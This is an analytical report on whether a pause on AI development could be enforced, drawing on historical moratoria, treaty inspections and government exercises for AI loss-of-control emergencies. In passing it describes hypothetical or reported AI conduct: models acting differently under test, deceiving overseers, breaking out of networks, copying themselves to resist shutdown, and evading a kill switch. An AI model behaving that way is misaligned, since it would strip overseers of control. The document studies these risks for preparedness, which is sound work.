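In 1973, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared they might create a microbe that spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of **recombinant DNA** experiments. Nobody inspected laboratories, so compliance depended on colleagues, journals and funding bodies, but no violations are known. The halt lasted seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments.

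The scientists gave up very little, because the technique was about a year old and nobody was selling anything made with it. Genentech, the first major company built on it, opened only in 1976. The scientists were also asking for a halt to their own work, unlike most people who signed the 2023 letter on AI.

Public alarm about radioactive fallout led to the **nuclear test moratorium** of 1958–61. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no agreed inspections, so each relied on its own seismographs and air samples, which easily detected large explosions above ground but could miss small ones underground. The moratorium held for nearly three years, even though France, which hadn't joined, tested its first bomb in 1960 and President Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume testing.

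The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. The series that followed included the largest bomb ever tested and must have taken months to prepare. The United States responded with a small underground test two weeks later, but didn't resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. Everyone could see the breach at once, but only the Soviet Union had prepared for it.

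A government can also pause research by refusing to pay for it. In October 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It acted after government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox. Monitoring was fairly simple because officials held the grant records. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later let ten of them continue. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such experiments.

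This pause did not cover privately funded research or foreign laboratories. Scientists and politicians still dispute whether some American-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan should have counted under its definition. Pausing government funding would work poorly for AI because companies pay for frontier models themselves.

The **Biological Weapons Convention** shows how badly a ban can fail without monitoring. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because they added little to America's nuclear arsenal. The treaty opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

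The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. The treaty remains in force, but negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

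The Soviet programme also shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers, even when a project is very large. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, but about 15 years passed before someone who knew as much as Pasechnik defected. Most employees knew only their own part of the work, and leaving the country was very hard.

### Inspections and the 1963 hotline

Nuclear arms control worked better when inspectors could visit. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991, and each side's inspectors checked the other's work. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

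Inspections can also stop while a treaty is still in force. Under the New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, each side could make up to 18 inspection visits a year. Both sides suspended the visits in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A pause on AI that relied on weekly visits to data centres would need a plan for periods when inspectors couldn't travel.

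The Moscow–Washington hotline had a more modest purpose than these treaties, which was to speed up communication between the two leaders. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, their urgent messages had taken hours to arrive. The governments signed a memorandum in June 1963, and the line opened 71 days later. It was a teleprinter link, and an annex to the memorandum specified the cable route, the backup radio circuit and the equipment. Operators sent test messages around the clock.

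By that standard, the American-Chinese channel wasn't unusually late as of mid-November. But the American and Soviet governments had already decided what they were building when they signed in 1963, while the United States and China announced a channel in 2026 and left the definition of an incident for later.

### Would a pause on AI meet the same conditions?

Four features seem to have helped restraint hold: few actors, visible activity, a low cost of stopping, and inspections.

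| Case | Few actors? | Visible to outsiders? | Cheap to stop? | Inspections? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, a small field | Partly, through journals and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, for seven months |
| Nuclear tests | Yes, three governments | Above ground, yes; small underground tests, no | No | No | For nearly three years |
| Gain-of-function funding | Yes, one funder | Yes, through grant records | Cheap for the government, costly for the laboratories | Grant oversight | Yes, with exemptions |
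| Biological weapons | No | No | Disputed: America thought so, the Soviet leadership did not | No | No, in the Soviet case |
| INF missiles | Yes, two governments | Mostly | Moderately | Yes, until 2001 | Yes at first; disputed later |
| AI pause | Yes for training the largest models | Large sites, yes; research on algorithms, no | No | None agreed | No agreement to test |

AI has the first feature for now, since only a handful of companies, almost all American or Chinese, can train a frontier model. That would change during a long pause as countries outside it caught up, and France's first nuclear bomb shows how soon an outsider can do so. An agreement about running existing models would involve far more people from the start, because one server is enough to run a model.

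How easily violations can be detected depends on what the agreement prohibits. Satellites can find a data centre that draws tens of megawatts about as reliably as air sampling found atmospheric nuclear tests. Small clusters and new algorithms are harder to detect, like underground tests or work in a biological laboratory. In 1963, negotiators banned only the nuclear tests they could easily detect, those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The two superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. A ban limited to large training runs might similarly push developers into research on algorithms, which would make a later pause harder to verify.

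AI compares worst with earlier technologies in how much a pause would require people to give up. The biologists of 1974 gave up a few months' work on a technique that had no market. A government that paused AI would interrupt one of its most valuable industries and give up a technology it wants for its armed forces. In November, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and the Commerce Department tightened China's access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The losses from a pause might seem smaller to the American and Chinese governments after a serious accident.

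Inspection is the one feature that governments could choose to add. They already know how to count chips and visit sites, but they took decades to accept comparable inspections of missiles. In early 1963, American negotiators wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet government offered three. They couldn't agree, so that year's Limited Test Ban Treaty left out underground testing.

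On this comparison, a short halt to very large training runs looks achievable, though not soon. Like the test moratorium, it would involve few parties and a breach would be fairly visible, but one side could secretly prepare to restart. A ban on dangerous AI research would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, and judging by the record, there is little reason to expect anyone to enforce it.

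### Were the cases chosen to fit?

Five historical cases can't show which of four features mattered most, because four features that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, and five cases cover at most five of those combinations. People who already believe in inspections can find support in a treaty that lacked them and failed.

Other agreements fit this pattern less well. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer, has worked well even though almost every country has joined. Industry had substitutes to sell, and members could restrict trade with countries that stayed out. An agreement may therefore not need a small membership if countries lose by staying out. Inspections may also not be enough if a government is determined to cheat. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and accepted inspectors, but kept part of its arsenal.

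The record also leaves out violations that were never detected. The absence of known violations is weak evidence of compliance when nobody was checking, as in 1974. The world learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme because of an accident, defectors and the collapse of the Soviet Union. If the programme had been better hidden, the Biological Weapons Convention would have looked like a success.

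The comparisons are still useful for finding ways an AI pause could fail, since a single case can show one. The Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing in 1961 shows that a country can prepare to break a pause while appearing to comply, so inspectors of an AI pause should look for preparations to restart as well as for forbidden training. But these cases are not enough to estimate the percentage chance that an AI pause would hold.

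### Agreements drafted in advance

The London think tank Chatham House argues that crises tend to bring existing ways of governing a technology into use and rarely produce new ones, because officials in an emergency have no time to negotiate from scratch. It therefore recommends drafting agreements now and keeping them ready.

Its main precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration that warm the climate. An American-led draft had existed for years before governments were ready to adopt it. They could then move quickly because they had already argued about most of the wording, some of it in informal discussions where nobody had to defend an official position.

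Chatham House sets three requirements for such a draft. First, governments must agree beforehand on its scope, main obligations and language, and in general terms on how to handle violations. Second, the draft should consist of parts that governments can combine to suit the emergency, with a way to amend it later. Third, those who carry it out must be ready to use existing enforcement bodies. Governments could also set red lines in advance, so that crossing one activates a particular part, such as a duty to share reports of a threat.

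An agreement to pause AI might include a limit on training runs, an exchange of chip inventories, a schedule of inspections and an end date. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute already covers much of this, though no government helped write it. Officials would have to keep any such draft up to date, because better algorithms would let developers train more capable systems each year within a fixed limit.

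The Kigali Amendment is an encouraging precedent, but it was negotiated under easier conditions than an emergency agreement on AI would be. There was no emergency, and governments were amending the Montreal Protocol, which already had working institutions and nearly universal membership. AI has no equivalent treaty. Chatham House's proposal would also let governments agree on a draft while postponing hard questions about enforcement and who bears the costs. That makes drafting easier, but governments would have to settle those questions during the crisis, when a government that suspects its rival of cheating will be least willing to compromise. Chatham House concedes that using a ready draft would still depend on political will at the time.

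The test ban talks are a closer precedent. In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain put forward two draft treaties on the same day. One banned all nuclear tests and required inspections on each country's territory, while the other banned only tests that countries could detect from outside. After the crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than ten months to sign a treaty based on the second draft. A treaty banning all tests didn't open for signature until 1996, and it still hasn't entered into force.

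## Exercises, expert assessments and surveys of preparedness

American agencies and think tanks have rehearsed AI crises in dozens of exercises, many of them about losing control of an AI system, and several groups of experts have assessed how ready governments are. The exercises and assessments mostly point to the same two problems: governments have no plan, and it is unclear who would be in charge.

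### RAND's 2025 report, 16 months later

RAND published an analysis of loss-of-control emergencies in July 2025, a year after the first federal exercise on AI and a year before the Hugging Face attack. Somani and colleagues examine detection, escalation and containment, and identify what governments and developers lack for each.

On detection, the report found no consensus about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Developers did most of the testing and monitoring themselves, few outsiders validated the results, and a model might behave differently in a test. Company frameworks took inconsistent approaches to escalation, and there was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The report considered ordinary containment tools such as firewalls essential but possibly insufficient, especially if a system gains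 control of significant resources before anyone notices.

The escalation gap looks like the report's most prescient point. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face attack but let the test continue. The table compares some of the report's recommendations with the situation in early December 2026.

| Recommendation | What has happened |
|---|---|
| A shared definition of loss of control, with criteria for detecting it | Not done; the EU's Code, the state laws and the bills in Congress all use different wording |
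| Escalation protocols and regular training at developers | Partly done; OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious breach in time |
| Mandatory incident reports | Partly done; the EU and California have them, and New York and Illinois will from January |
| Safeguards for whistleblowers | Partly done; California protects employees against retaliation |
| Tracking of computing resources | Started; Nvidia plans compulsory tracking for some foreign customers, and Congress is considering a wider duty |
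| International coordination | Started; the American-Chinese incident channel was not operating in mid-November |
| Rapid and flexible containment | Partly done; OpenAI wants automatic shutdowns for severe cases, but no American law requires them |

Companies still differ over escalation. Axios reported in September that Anthropic was focusing more on whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically. Its monitors can flag suspicious behaviour, delay a risky action and alert a person, who then decides what to do.

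*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, applies "indications and warning", intelligence analysts' term for signs that an attack is coming, to loss of control. No government has adopted common criteria, and the institute, as a think tank, can't make them do so.

### Fifty people and a rogue system

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the most relevant exercise, RAND's Robot Insurgency game. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of them at the most senior level. The others were analysts, 15 of them junior. One run had only one participant with government experience.

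Each run lasted two hours. Participants played the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. In the first turn, they learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were autonomous AI agents, which were now spreading around the world and taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

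The first turn was difficult because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise forces around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. Wrongly blaming China could therefore start a confrontation with the country whose help they needed most.

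Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But in all four runs, players questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the affected machines. They didn't know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They wanted manual backups, and some wanted physical shutdown switches built into machines.

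In the second turn, players proposed counterattacks ranging from isolating one data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons, the most extreme of the options in RAND's technical study. Players in every run also wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis. One group pointed out that the rogue system would probably have compromised the phone and internet networks officials would use to coordinate. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but couldn't agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment responders needed.

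The game is good evidence that plans were missing, because experienced officials asked for them and nobody could produce any. Their doubts about a shutdown fit the Brown University paper on electricity law, which reached a similar conclusion by a very different method. The game made attribution somewhat easier than it was in the real attack on Hugging Face. Players had an answer after a week, but the company did not learn whose agents had broken in until nine days after the attack began.

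The RAND game is much weaker evidence about how a real crisis would unfold. RAND wrote a scenario in which the agents had already spread everywhere, so it isn't surprising that players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The rogue system also followed a script and could not react to the players. An adviser who suggests an electromagnetic pulse in a two-hour game doesn't face the resulting blackout, and in a real crisis advisers might be far more cautious, or might panic. Smith and colleagues acknowledge some of this by planning further runs in which players receive better tools or ready-made playbooks to criticise.

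### Other exercises

The US government held its first AI exercise in June 2024. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reports that more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia responding to a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. The organisers promised a playbook for sharing information about such incidents, and CISA published one in January 2025. Because the exercise focused on protecting AI systems and the organisations that use them, it is useful preparation for incidents such as a hacked chatbot, but only partly for a model that acts against its own developer.

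Some later exercises had a human adversary. In July 2026, members of Congress took part in a war game about AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). *Nextgov* reported on the game the day after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, which had no hostile state behind it.

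RAND's own series is now much larger. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 loss-of-control games held between June 2025 and February 2026, with scenarios that included European energy, the Korean Peninsula, and business and civil society. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers a separate set of seven games in which China used disinformation to exploit anger over AI and job losses, then attacked AI infrastructure. Players again struggled to identify the attacker in time to respond, and they worried that state and local officials would face the attack first, without clear communication from federal agencies. Poor communication would also matter with a rogue AI system, since California's recommendations would give state officials their own shutdown power.

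The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. It concludes that races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for limiting catastrophic risks. With so many games, one unusual group of players is less likely to have skewed these conclusions. But all the games share the designers' assumptions about how AI develops, and if the rules make racing dangerous, playing more games won't correct for that.

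### What the companies are planning for

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event, according to an October 2026 Axios report that appears in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises but said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

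This seems to be mainly preparation for the political consequences. The planners assume Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI, and they spend most of their effort educating members of Congress. They expect three obstacles to a shutdown: Congress may not understand the technology well enough, slowing the construction of AI infrastructure could hurt a fragile economy, and people have already downloaded too many open-weight models.

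The companies have an interest in telling legislators that a shutdown is impractical, but the third obstacle is real. The second obstacle applies to halting the whole industry. An order against one dangerous model wouldn't require anyone to stop building data centres, and when Anthropic withdrew two models in June, its other models kept running. Planners who treat the two cases alike could persuade Congress to reject a power to shut down a single model because halting the whole industry would be ruinous.

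Because the exercises are private, outsiders can't tell whether any company has practised shutting down its main product. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that paused its tests after a kill switch failed to stop an agent. Rehearsing a shutdown is an easy way to find that kind of fault.

### Three assessments of national readiness

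In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote three plausible scenarios and examined how US federal officials would detect and respond to each. The scenarios were a loss of control, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor, and a released model that helps users make biological weapons.

In the loss-of-control scenario, a company's existing AI makes its research two to three times faster, and a new model makes it ten times faster. Tests suggest that the new model will soon be able to deceive its overseers and break out of the company's network. The company uses it anyway because of competition. Some employees are alarmed, but they don't know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

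The scenario was speculative in 2024. METR estimates that AI has since nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, so the scenario's starting point is no longer far off, but the large jump that follows is still speculative.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), supports the Trump administration's aim of American leadership in AI and warns against burdensome regulation. It still calls the status quo insufficient, because expertise is concentrated in a few companies and their voluntary sharing of information will probably become inadequate as it gets more costly for them. It considers the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 a good foundation but finds gaps in its coverage, authority and implementation.

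Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns for better disaster preparation, argue in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that Australia would handle an AI emergency with the wrong plan. The country's cyber response plan covers threats to the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. A model that copies itself while resisting shutdown might not fit that definition, so the wrong people could end up leading the response. Grundy and Sadler want Australia to follow China, whose national emergency plan already lists AI.

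Their argument about definitions is weaker for the incidents that have happened so far. The Medicare breach was unauthorised access to a computer system, which is an ordinary cyber incident whoever commits it. The breach better supports their warning that AI companies and emergency officials shouldn't meet for the first time during a crisis, since OpenAI ended up reporting it to a publicly listed email address.

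| | Wasil and colleagues | CNAS | Open Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should lead | A new AI emergency response unit | The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for AI risks generally | Existing crisis coordinators, under a dedicated AI plan |
| Information from companies | Regular interviews, a hotline, and auditors based inside companies | Better voluntary sharing, with a mandatory scheme ready if that fails | Relationships and expectations settled beforehand |
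| Planning | Red lines that activate a response plan | Contingency plans that speed up policy decisions | Agreed decisions about who can authorise what |
| Practice | Regular drills | Regular exercises with companies and non-profits | AI scenarios in the national exercise programme |
| Other countries | Shared red lines and fast emergency communication | Cooperation on incident response, including with adversaries | Direct contacts, especially in the United States |

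All three recommend a written plan, a named leader, regular practice and foreign contacts. Their agreement is some evidence for these measures, but people who write about AI preparedness tend to read one another's work and to favour more preparedness. The support from CNAS is probably the strongest evidence, because CNAS is wary of regulation.

They disagree about who should lead, and so do American officials. The AI Kill Switch Act would make CISA responsible for shutdown orders, but the White House left CISA out of its AI task force, and experts warned that the group could have trouble working with the operators of critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). The Future Society, a non-profit that works with officials to test how existing AI laws would handle a crisis, says no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability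 threshold. In the Northgate story, one company lost most of a day over who could turn off a few machines, and a government that has to choose a lead agency during an emergency could lose more time than that.

### Experts' estimates of the risk

Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 researchers to assess 24 risks from AI. The respondents put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 12% with efforts to reduce the risk, and above 20% without them, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

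The survey's estimate is not the chance of losing control, because the category includes AI that helps people build chemical or biological weapons, which is misuse. The survey also defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would count.

Individual experts give similar figures for much worse outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the risk at 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone offering such a number is "really just making a wild guess". There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so the estimates are better evidence that many informed people take the risk seriously than of its size.

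### What the public wants

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite.

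Support for a pause is a little lower. In a Public First poll of 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, 48% wanted to pause development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted it to continue. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 58% of respondents on the left and 44% on the right supported a pause. In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Very few respondents wanted to stop AI altogether. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, so the survey could be cited for or against a slowdown.

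The news probably affected all three results. Amodei had called for slower development on 12 September, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning of human extinction. But concern was still high in October, when an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

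News organisations and a university research centre commissioned or ran these four polls. Campaign groups also commission polls, and their questions deserve more suspicion. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. That matches the AP-NORC figure, but the two questions are different. Most people can easily agree that a technology should be safe first, and the 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe and controllable with people who would ban it.

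None of these results measures support for a shutdown order against a service that people already use. Eight in ten Americans might want AI under human control and still be angry if an official cut off software their employer or hospital relies on, particularly if the alarm proved false. Pollsters could ask about such an order directly, specifying which official would give it, what evidence would be required and how long the interruption would last.
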